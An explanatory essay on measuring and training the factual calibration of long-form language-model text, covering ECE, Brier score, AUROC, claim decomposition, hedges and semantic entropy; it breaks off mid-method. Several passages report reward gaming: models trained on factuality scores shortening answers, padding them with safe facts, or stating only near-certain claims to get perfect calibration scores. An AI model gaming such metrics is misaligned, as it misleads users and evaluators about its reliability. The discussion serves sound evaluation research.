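# Can the Factual Calibration of Long-Form AI Text Be Solved, or Does Free Text Leave Too Much Open?

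## What calibration means for one answer and for a page of text

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, and if the forecaster's other probabilities also match how often it rains. The same test applies to a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The model is calibrated if 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true, 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence are true, and so on.

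A reader who knows only a model's accuracy cannot tell which of its sentences to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. One attaches low confidence to its errors, so its users know where to look, while the other's errors look just like its correct answers. The researchers also reviewed the public technical reports of nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. They attribute this mostly to habit, since a calibration score needs only a confidence and a judgment of right or wrong for each item, and most benchmarks already supply both. They make an exception for open-ended text, where researchers have not settled how to define either one. This exception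 is large because most current uses of language models involve open-ended text.

### One question, one answer

For a question with a single answer the definition takes one line. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote it for networks that sort images and documents into classes:

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The formula means that, among answers given with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) applied the same formula to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with p as the confidence that the model's answer to an arithmetic question was right.

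The formula describes a collection of answers. A single answer given a probability of 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows whether the model is calibrated. A model that assigns 0.3 to every answer and gets three in ten right satisfies the formula, so calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Calibration can also vary with the kind of question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to predict which trivia questions it could answer, and its predictions tended to be poorly calibrated on arithmetic and programming problems.

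To check the formula on real data, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compute the share of correct answers in each. A reliability diagram plots that share against the confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

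ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, so two published figures are not always comparable. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with the same number of predictions in each.

### Ten claims about one person

Suppose a model writes a short biography containing ten claims, and someone has separated and checked them. Five claims have a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are true. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and three are true.

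Claims given a confidence of 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. Claims given a confidence of 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.6, so there is no gap. Each bin holds half of the claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Ten claims are too few to show overconfidence, though that result looks like a mild case of it. Five claims can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% true, so the bin at 0.9 will show a gap of at least 0.1 however well calibrated the model is. With these stated confidences, the page's ECE cannot be lower than 0.05. Calibration studies pool thousands of claims for this reason, and even then the estimate is somewhat biased.

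Another model could write the same biography, in which seven of the ten claims are true, and assign a confidence of 0.7 to every claim. All ten claims would fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE would be zero, which is better than the first model's. But the scores wouldn't help a reader find the three false claims, because every claim has the same score. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) describes a 1982 example of the same problem. In a place where it rains on half of all days, one of two forecasters is perfectly calibrated just by announcing a 50% chance of rain every day.

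In practice, a model that states the same confidence for every question can be better calibrated than one that judges each question separately. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on multiplication and division. Its calibration error on the new problems was 19.0%, while using the same confidence for every question gave an error of 8.5%.

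Two other measures detect this trick. One is ranking, which papers report as AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The ten-claim biography has seven true claims and three false ones, which make 21 true-false pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in eight pairs and the same confidence in ten, so the score is (8 + 5) / 21, or about 0.62. The lazy model ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Unlike ECE, though, ranking doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy, so adding 0.05 to every confidence leaves the ranking score unchanged.

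The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. In the biography, the four true claims at 0.9 add 0.01 each and the false one adds 0.81. The three true claims at 0.6 add 0.16 each and the two false ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.05, which divided by ten claims gives a score of 0.205. The lazy model's score is slightly worse, at 0.21.

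| Confidences on the ten claims | ECE | Brier score | Ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| All ten at 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Five at 0.8, five at 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

The Brier score can tell these cases apart because it is the sum of calibration error and refinement. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) credits this split to a 1963 paper by Sanders. The calibration error, here in squared form, is 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005, for the first model and zero for the lazy one. Refinement measures how mixed each group of claims is. A group in which a fraction a of the claims is true contributes a × (1 − a), so a group that is all true or all false contributes nothing. Refinement is 0.200 for the first model and 0.210 for the lazy one. Lowering the 0.9s to 0.8, as in the last row, removes the calibration error without changing refinement. A model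 can therefore fix its calibration by changing the probabilities it states, but to improve its refinement it needs some way to tell true claims from false ones.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that she actually holds, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score this takes two lines to check. Say a claim is true with probability q and the model states p. The expected penalty is

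q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the expected score is best only when the model reports its confidence honestly. Many sensible-looking scores lack this property. One is the unsquared distance between confidence and outcome. For a claim that is true with probability 0.6, the expected distance is 0.6 − 0.2p, which is smallest at p = 1. Anyone training a model to be calibrated has to choose a reward, and an improper score like this one would push the model to state certainty about claims that are false four times in ten.

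### Where a confidence comes from

All of these formulas need a confidence value as input. A language model has no single measure of its confidence, so researchers use four substitutes.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. Long strings get small products, so many studies use the geometric mean per token instead. But the same claim can be written as many different strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and that it is not clear how to turn the token probabilities into confidence in the answer these share. Multiple-choice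 questions avoid this problem because the answer is one letter.

Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and comparing the answers. In the simplest version, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes, the confidence is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. For long text, the method scores each claim separately, and a claim that recurs in most of the model's other drafts gets a high score.

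A third method is to ask the model whether its claim is true. Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, showed it that answer, and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True", which they call P(True). The wording of the answer has little effect on this measurement, because it uses the probability of a single word. The method worked better when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts at the question.

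The last of the four, verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model states in its text, such as "61%" or "medium confidence". It is the only one an ordinary reader sees, and it needs no access to the model's internals. It has also been poorly calibrated. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions with short answers, models give a confidence percentage with each answer. When the exam first appeared, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025, the most accurate model on the leaderboard had reached 25% accuracy with a calibration error of 50%, and the lowest calibration error of any model was 34%.

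The four can disagree, even for one model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) tested OpenAI's models of that year in two ways on the same set of short factual questions. When o1-preview answered each question 100 times, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being right, but the percentages that models stated left a lot of room for improvement. Papers also use the term "self-consistency" for different measures. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* uses it for the share of samples that agree, while *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for the average percentage stated by the samples in the majority. On that second measure, extra training cut the ECE of the models tested from 17.6% to 9.7% on questions like those in training, and from 30.5%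 to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones, so calibration was still imperfect even on questions with one answer.

### From an answer to a page

A biography can be right about some facts and wrong about others. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in text by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The paper's method, now the usual one for long text, splits the text into atomic claims (short statements of one fact each), retrieves evidence for each claim from a source chosen in advance, and labels the claim as supported or not. The FActScore of an answer is the share of its claims that the source supports.

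They built the method on biographies because they contain many specific, checkable statements. They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims, and a second group checked each claim against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. The answers contained between 26 and 41 claims on average. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. An automated version, which used a language model to split the text into claims and label them, came within two percentage points of the human scores. O'Connor (2025) reproduces these results in *Factuality*, a set of university lecture slides, and notes that scores are much higher now.

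Min and colleagues state that the method assumes there is no dispute over whether the source supports a claim, every claim counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The score measures whether claims are supported rather than whether they are true, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits counts as an error. It also measures only precision, so a model that writes three safe sentences can outscore one that writes a full and mostly correct page.

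FActScore measures only accuracy. To measure calibration, each claim also needs a confidence. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe the now common method, which is to split the response, score each unit, and combine the scores if the user wants one number for the whole text. Once each claim has a confidence and a label, the measures from the ten-claim example apply unchanged. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC on four long-form benchmarks.

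It matters whether confidence is calibrated for the whole response or for each claim. Response-level calibration compares a single confidence for the whole answer with the share of its claims that are true. Claim-level calibration compares a separate confidence for each claim with that claim's label. A score of 0.7 for the ten-claim biography would be perfect at the response level, but, as with the lazy model, the reader could not tell which claims were true. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a similar problem with ranking. If a study pools claims from many answers, a model can rank well just by being more confident on easy prompts than on hard ones, even if it fails to separate true claims from false ones within any one answer. The paper also warns that free text can be split into claims in more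 than one way, and that errors in the labels distort the scores.

Whether this amounts to calibrating a page of text is disputed. One view is that free text is too unconstrained, because the model chooses the claims, their level of detail and the words that express doubt, which leaves no fixed set of items against which to check its confidence. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) represents the opposing view that individual claims can serve as the items, and that a model is calibrated if its confidence in a claim matches the share of claims made with that confidence that are true. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues call a text calibrated if people who have read it make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

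## The case that free text is too unconstrained to calibrate

Whoever writes a trivia test decides which questions count and which answers are right before any model takes it. The argument against long-form calibration is that nobody decides these things in advance for a page of prose, because the model makes those choices as it writes. The argument has five premises.

1. To score calibration, a researcher needs a list of items, a confidence for each item, and a verdict of true or false on each.
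2. In a test with short answers, the researcher fixes the list. In free text the model does, because it chooses the wording, the claims, how specific to be, how much to pack into one statement, how to express doubt, and what to build on earlier claims.
3. Each of these choices can change the calibration score while the model's knowledge stays the same.
4. No neutral rule settles the choices. A researcher can adopt one, but a colleague can adopt a different and equally reasonable rule and get a different score.
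5. A model trained on the score can improve it by choosing differently, without getting any better at judging what is true.

On this view, free text has no calibration of its own to measure, and training a model on a substitute measure mostly teaches it to exploit that measure.

These premises come from researchers who went on to work on the problem, and none of them concludes that free text is too unconstrained to calibrate. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, write that ECE and the Brier score break down on open-ended questions, because the possible answers are unbounded and two very differently worded answers can both be right, and then propose a replacement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat the lack of a definition for open-ended text as an open challenge and call for more research. The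 evidence for the argument is therefore scattered, and most of it addresses only one way in which free text is unconstrained at a time.

### One claim, many wordings

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, and wrote in the same paper that a model's token probabilities measure uncertainty about how to word a claim. A person who says that a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence in the vaccine, not in the wording. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the model's confidence in the claim is very high.

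Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to a true claim, spread evenly over 200 wordings, so that each wording gets 0.004. The other 0.2 goes to a false claim with only one natural wording. That sentence is then fifty times as probable as any sentence stating the true claim. Anyone who took a sentence's probability as the model's confidence in the claim would wrongly conclude that the model is more confident in the false one.

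Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases would recover the 0.8, and this is feasible for short answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.94 for the three strings but 0.33 for the two meanings. For a complex claim, though, Lin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the space of paraphrases is "vast and hard to demarcate".

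With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, so nobody can list all the ones that state a given claim. Someone also has to decide which strings count, such as whether "she left the company in 1949" makes the same claim as "she resigned in 1949". Kuhn and colleagues treat two sentences as equivalent if each implies the other, but they acknowledge that theories of meaning are contested. Image classifiers don't have this problem because their classes don't overlap.

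Length adds another distortion, since longer strings have lower probabilities. The usual correction is to average over tokens, but as Kuhn and colleagues point out, this assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. A page with thirty claims has more opportunities for error than a page with three.

Sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often a claim recurs has the same problem. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies model errors by the methods that could detect them. For long text, it leaves open how to match a claim across drafts that paraphrase or reorder it, and how to assign the claim a token-based confidence when different drafts express it in different tokens.

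### What to say, and in how much detail

Prompts differ in how much they leave to the model. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as the number of distinct outputs a model considers for a prompt. The number of correct outputs ranges from one, for a factual question with a single answer, to infinity, for an open creative task. "Write an email" leaves more open than "Write an email to Dan".

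Counting a model's generation space directly would take infinitely many samples. The researchers therefore built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt clearly leaves more open than the other, and tested whether eight existing measures of uncertainty or diversity could identify the more open prompt. On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the best measure for each model was right on 60% to 75% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The test cannot show whether a wrong answer came from a poor measure or from the model misjudging how open the prompt was.

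The choice of claims matters because calibration is measured over a set of claims, and in free text the model chooses that set. Suppose two models have identical knowledge of a politician. Each gets twenty facts right 95% of the time and another twenty right 60% of the time, and each states everything with 95% confidence. One writes only the first twenty facts and has a calibration error of zero, while the other writes all forty, gets 77.5% right, and has an error of 17.5 percentage points. A researcher could decide which claims deserve checking, but *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes this judgment as subjective. Earlier work used criteria as different as public interest and potential harm.

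After settling on a fact, the model still has to choose how precisely to state it. *InFact* (2025) gives the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, where the name of a hospital, "Honolulu" and "United States" are all correct answers. Less precise claims are easier to get right. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) points out that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name, but would be much less likely to guess the city correctly.

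In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four models for the birth and death dates of prominent people and measured how accuracy changed when the dates were made less precise. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, was right 38.36% of the time. When the researchers cut its more precise dates down to the year, the same answers were right 74.53% of the time. For LFM2.5-1.2B, an even smaller model, cutting dates down to the century raised accuracy from 13.84% to 87.11%. If Ministral had attached a confidence of 75% to every date, someone checking only the years would have found it well calibrated, while someone checking the dates as written would have found it overconfident by about 37 percentage points.

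### Where one claim ends

Someone has to split a page into claims before checking it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) gives "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" as an example of a claim that needs further splitting. Babbage was English, so the whole sentence counts as one false claim, with an accuracy of zero. Splitting it into a claim about his nationality and one about his profession raises the accuracy to one half. Adding the implied claim "Charles Babbage was a person" raises it to two-thirds. The paper notes that the number and nature of the claims behind a FActScore depend entirely on how the metric splits the text.

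According to *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), the definition of "atomic" has long been disputed. The paper's definition draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, a theory that the world consists of simple facts that cannot be broken down further. Under this definition, an atomic claim is an indivisible minimal fact about a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. This still leaves room for disagreement. A date of birth looks like one property of one person, but a model can get the year right and the day wrong, and it would then be fairer to score the date as three claims.

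Amit and colleagues point out other problems besides the ambiguity of splitting. Many claims have "multiple valid realizations", so a checker can't simply compare the text with a reference answer, and others may be impossible to verify without outside knowledge. Their benchmark, SALT, avoids these problems by using only tasks with a single correct output. Sentences can also be ambiguous, and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* notes that existing splitting methods either ignore this ambiguity or assume it can always be resolved.

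### What "possible" means

In ordinary prose a model expresses doubt with words such as "possibly" and "I think", which have no fixed numerical value. In research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), speakers and listeners apply "possible" to probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. So if half of the claims that a model calls possible are true, the model is underconfident by 33 percentage points for a reader who takes the word to mean 17%, and overconfident by 39 points for a reader who takes it to mean 89%.

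People also hedge for reasons unrelated to likelihood, such as politeness, and they hedge more when speaking to a boss or a teacher. Listeners, in turn, interpret hedges differently depending on the stakes. They take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common.

One way around this would be to let each model use hedges in its own way, as long as it was consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they computed the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it, based on how rarely the model's other answers contradicted them. They then checked how far this average was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the average error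 was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. All 13 models did worse across datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than most, with an error of 0.12, but its hedges all stood for similar levels of confidence, so a reader would learn little from which one it chose.

Hedges are also vague about what they apply to. As Ellinger and Groh observe, "probably March 10, 1879" leaves unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

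### Claims that depend on each other

A single confidence for a whole page, meaning the probability that everything on it is true, is nearly useless because small chances of error compound across claims. If a text contains thirty independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the whole text has about a 21% chance of being correct. For the text to be wholly correct 95% of the time, each claim would need to be right 99.8% of the time. The probability also depends heavily on length. The biographies in the FActScore study had between 26 and 41 claims on average, and at 95% per claim, the chance that the whole text is correct is 26% at the shorter length and 12% at the longer. Huang, Liu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Long-form Generations From Large Language Models*, reject a single true-or-false verdict for long-form text because an answer can be partially correct.

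The calculation also assumed that the claims are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that a page of thirty claims, each true 95% of the time, is wholly correct could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims are always all right or all wrong together, and 0% if the errors are spread out so that every page contains at least one. So even with perfectly calibrated confidence in each claim, we can infer very little about whether the whole page is correct.

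Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that claims in real answers are far from independent. They asked 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters five factual questions about each of 600 topics, first one at a time and then all five in a single prompt. Nearly all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Accuracy rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row.

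These streaks don't prove that one error causes the next. Half of the topics came from very popular Wikipedia pages and half from very obscure ones, so a run of correct answers may just mean the model knows the topic well. Either way, the right confidence for a claim depends on the text around it. In some texts the dependence is logical. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) represents an answer as a graph in which later claims depend on earlier ones, as the last step of a mathematical argument depends on the steps before it.

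### Four meanings of "intractable"

The claim that long-form calibration is intractable could mean that calibration is undefined, unmeasurable, untrainable or open to gaming in long-form text. These are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others.

If calibration is undefined, there is no fact about whether a given page is calibrated. The freedoms to set the level of detail, draw the boundaries between claims and hedge in words most directly support the view that it is undefined, because they change the formula's inputs. Researchers also use the word "calibration" for different properties of generated text. Yu and colleagues use it to mean that a model's generation space is as large as the task requires. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses it to mean that a model's uncertainty over the text it generates matches its error in predicting human-written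 text. Neither definition refers to whether any claim is true.

Even if calibration had an agreed definition, it might be impossible to compute. The main argument for this is that a claim can be worded in many ways. Sampling can stand in for a full list of wordings, but Kuhn and colleagues note that improbable sentences dominate the entropy of a model's output, which makes that entropy hard to estimate from a finite sample. Dependence between claims is also hard to account for, because thirty claims can be true or false in about a billion combinations. Measuring calibration requires judging whether each claim is true, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that no reliable method exists for verifying a long response accurately, and that human checking is slow and expensive.

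Untrainable means that a score exists but can't be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the reward each receives, so the scoring has to be fast. VeriScore, an automated fact-checking method, took about two minutes per response before Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds. But a fast score still doesn't identify which words earned the reward. *FARCA* (2026) calls this the "noisy factual credit assignment problem", and dependence between claims makes it worse, because a mistake in the second claim may cause the fifth to be false. *Think Through Uncertainty* also reports that training for calibration and factual accuracy at the same time causes the two to interfere.

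A score that steers the model may still be open to gaming, mainly through the choice of claims and their level of detail. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were correct, its answers became shorter and less detailed, because an answer with one correct fact scores as high as an answer with fifty. Rewarding detail as well did not prevent gaming. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. *Core* (2024) raises the possibility that a model could pad an answer with obvious or repeated facts. Under the rules of *TruthfulQA* (2021), a model that answers every question with "No comment" counts as perfectly truthful.

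Those scores measure accuracy, but the same trick works on calibration. A model can get an ECE of zero and a perfect Brier score by filling a page with facts it could hardly get wrong and stating each with full confidence. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards a model for reporting its true confidence in the claims it makes, but it doesn't constrain which claims the model chooses.

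## The reply that single claims can be calibrated

One reply to the argument from free text is that a page of prose, once written, is a fixed list of atomic claims. Each claim is true or false, so the formula for short answers applies to the list. Similarly, a political commentator chooses which elections to predict, but a checker can still collect the predictions she made with 80% confidence and count how many came true.

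People who make this reply concede that the model chose the claims. This kind of score covers only what is on the page, just as the commentator's record doesn't cover the elections she ignored. The reply also depends on a checker being able to split and label the text well enough, which is a separate dispute. Given such a checker, researchers can test whether anyone can attach to each claim a confidence that matches how often claims with that confidence are true.

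### Two definitions

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* defines calibration at both levels. Its claim-level definition is the formula for short answers, with "claim" in place of "answer". For the response level, let y be the share of a response's claims that are true. A model is calibrated if

Pr(share true = y | probability given to y = β) = β, for every β from 0 to 1.

This definition is harder to use because it needs a probability for every possible share of true claims in a response. In its experiments, the study instead evaluates its claim-based methods by averaging the confidences of the claims in a response and comparing this average with the share of claims that are true.

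Averaging lets errors cancel. Suppose half of the claims on a page have a confidence of 0.9, the other half have 0.5, and 70% of each half is true. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the page looks perfectly calibrated. But every confidence is off by 20 percentage points, and the difference between them leads the reader to trust one half more than the other for no reason.

### One claim and ten drafts

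The study compares two families of confidence scores, one based on whether the model repeats a claim across several answers and the other based on the model's own rating of the claim.

Suppose a model writes a biography of a chemist that includes the claim that she left her company in 1949. A researcher has the model write ten more biographies from the same prompt, and a second model checks whether each one supports the claim. Four of the ten also give 1949, one gives 1951, and five don't mention her leaving.

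The simplest score is the share of all drafts that support the claim:

confidence = supporting drafts / all drafts = 4/10 = 0.4.

This treats silence as doubt. A draft may leave out her departure only because it spends its space on her research, so a second score counts only the drafts that take a position:

confidence = supporting drafts / (supporting drafts + conflicting drafts) = 4/5 = 0.8.

The third score is P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether the claim is true. It doesn't depend on the ten drafts. The study tested P(True) with the claim alone and with the surrounding text added. It also had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 10.

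So one claim from one model can have a confidence of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8. The second score did badly in the experiments, although in theory it looks like the best measure of the model's belief in a claim, because it separates that belief from whether the model happens to mention the claim.

### What seven open models showed

The researchers tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, dating from 2023 and 2024 and ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered LongFact's 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and described 7,917 things that users had asked chatbots about. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The table gives the range across the three smallest models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

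| Confidence score | Biographies: ECE | Biographies: AUROC | LongFact: ECE | LongFact: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all drafts that support the claim | 10.0–13.7% | 0.82–0.84 | 6.3–8.5% | 0.77–0.82 |
| Share among drafts that support or conflict | 37.4–42.2% | 0.64–0.66 | 11.6–13.4% | 0.59–0.63 |
| Probability of "True", claim alone | 29.3–32.6% | 0.75–0.76 | 14.3–20.4% | 0.67–0.75 |
| Probability of "True", with context | 24.8–35.5% | 0.75–0.78 | 11.9–15.7% | 0.74–0.78 |
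| Rating from 0 to 10 | 26.8–44.5% | 0.64–0.71 | 3.5–10.0% | 0.63–0.68 |

On biographies, the plain share of supporting drafts scored best on both measures. Its AUROC of 0.83 means that it ranks a true claim above a false one in about five pairs out of six, which is a lot of information to get from a model without looking anything up. Its calibration is much less impressive, with an ECE of about 10%, when the study takes about 1% as typical of a well-calibrated model.

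Invented details probably explain why ignoring drafts that don't mention a claim hurts calibration so much. Suppose the biography also mentions a regional prize that the chemist never won. One other draft invents the same prize and nine don't mention it, so the first formula gives 0.1 and the second gives 1. Other drafts rarely contradict a made-up detail, because they make up details about something else. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, the second formula had an ECE of 37.4% and a Brier score of 37.3%, which fits this explanation. If nearly every claim had a confidence near 1, both figures would roughly equal the share of false claims.

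A claim's absence from other drafts is therefore useful evidence, but it reflects the model's habits as well as its knowledge. A model that knew forty facts about a person and wrote down a different ten each time would get low scores for all of them. The study also found that confidence, measured by agreement between drafts, was lowest in the middle of an answer. The researchers suspect this is because openings and endings contain generic statements, such as that someone is famous, which most drafts repeat.

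The best ECE in the table is 3.5% on LongFact, which two models reached just by rating their own claims from 0 to 10. But their ratings were poor at separating true claims from false ones, with AUROCs of only 0.67 and 0.63. LongFact answers are mostly true, so a model can come close to calibration there by giving nearly every claim the same high rating, like the forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day. On the Brier score, which also counts refinement, the share of supporting drafts does better than the ratings for both models, with 11.4% against 12.0% for Llama 3 8B and 9.9% against 11.7% for Qwen2 7B.

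Errors were generally larger for claims than for whole responses. On biographies, the best score had an ECE of 5.4% to 8.5% over responses and 10.0% to 13.7% over claims. In one case, when Mistral 7B judged its claims in context, the error fell from 24.8% to 8.3%. The researchers conclude that a model can look well calibrated at the response level and still be poorly calibrated at the claim level. This can happen because errors on individual claims cancel out.

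Their Brier scores differ even more (3.3% against 17.8% for Llama 3 8B), but this comparison isn't fair. Because a claim is either true or false, even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.21. The same confidence gives a score of 0 for a response that is exactly 70% true.

Larger models had lower calibration error when they rated their own claims, but not when the researchers counted supporting drafts. On biographies, Llama 3's ECE with self-rating fell from 26.8% at 8 billion parameters to 10.6% at 70 billion, while with draft counting it was 10.0% at both sizes. Qwen2's self-rating error fell from 41.5% for the smallest model to 11.4% for the largest. If this trend holds, self-rating should become more competitive with draft counting as models improve.

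The two families also make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either one. The study's most successful rule takes a weighted average of two scores A and B but shifts the weight according to how far apart they are. With a little algebra the rule becomes

combined confidence = αA + (1 − α)B − γ(A − B)²,

where α is the usual weight and γ is a small constant. Disagreement between the scores counts as a reason for doubt. For Llama 3 8B this cut the ECE on biographies to 4.1% and raised the AUROC to 0.85, while a plain weighted average left the ECE at 10.9%. The researchers set the constants on a separate validation set, so the 4.1% is no longer the error of a raw score.

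### Semantic entropy and the factoid experiment

One weakness of counting supporting drafts is that a draft may move to another subject. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues avoid this by asking about each claim directly. They developed their method from one for short answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) describes that earlier method as a way to find confabulations, their term for errors that are arbitrary, so that the model gives a different answer if asked again.

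For a short question, the model answers ten times. As in the "Paris" example from Kuhn and colleagues, the method groups the answers by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group to get P(c), the probability of a meaning. Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over the meanings c.

If a model's token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can be used as P(c), and this worked about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and short question sets, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

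A biography needs more steps. Regenerating each sentence fails, because the new sentence may be about the person's family where the old one was about her job. The researchers did the following instead:

1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims, or factoids, such as "she left the company in 1949".
2. For each factoid, a language model writes six questions that it could answer, such as "When did she leave the company?"
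3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. For each question, the method groups the three new answers and the original factoid by meaning and computes the entropy.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the uncertainty of the factoid.

If all three new answers are 1949, the entropy for that question is zero. If one of them is 1951 instead, the groups have shares of 3/4 and 1/4 and the entropy is 0.56. Four different years would give the maximum entropy, 1.39.

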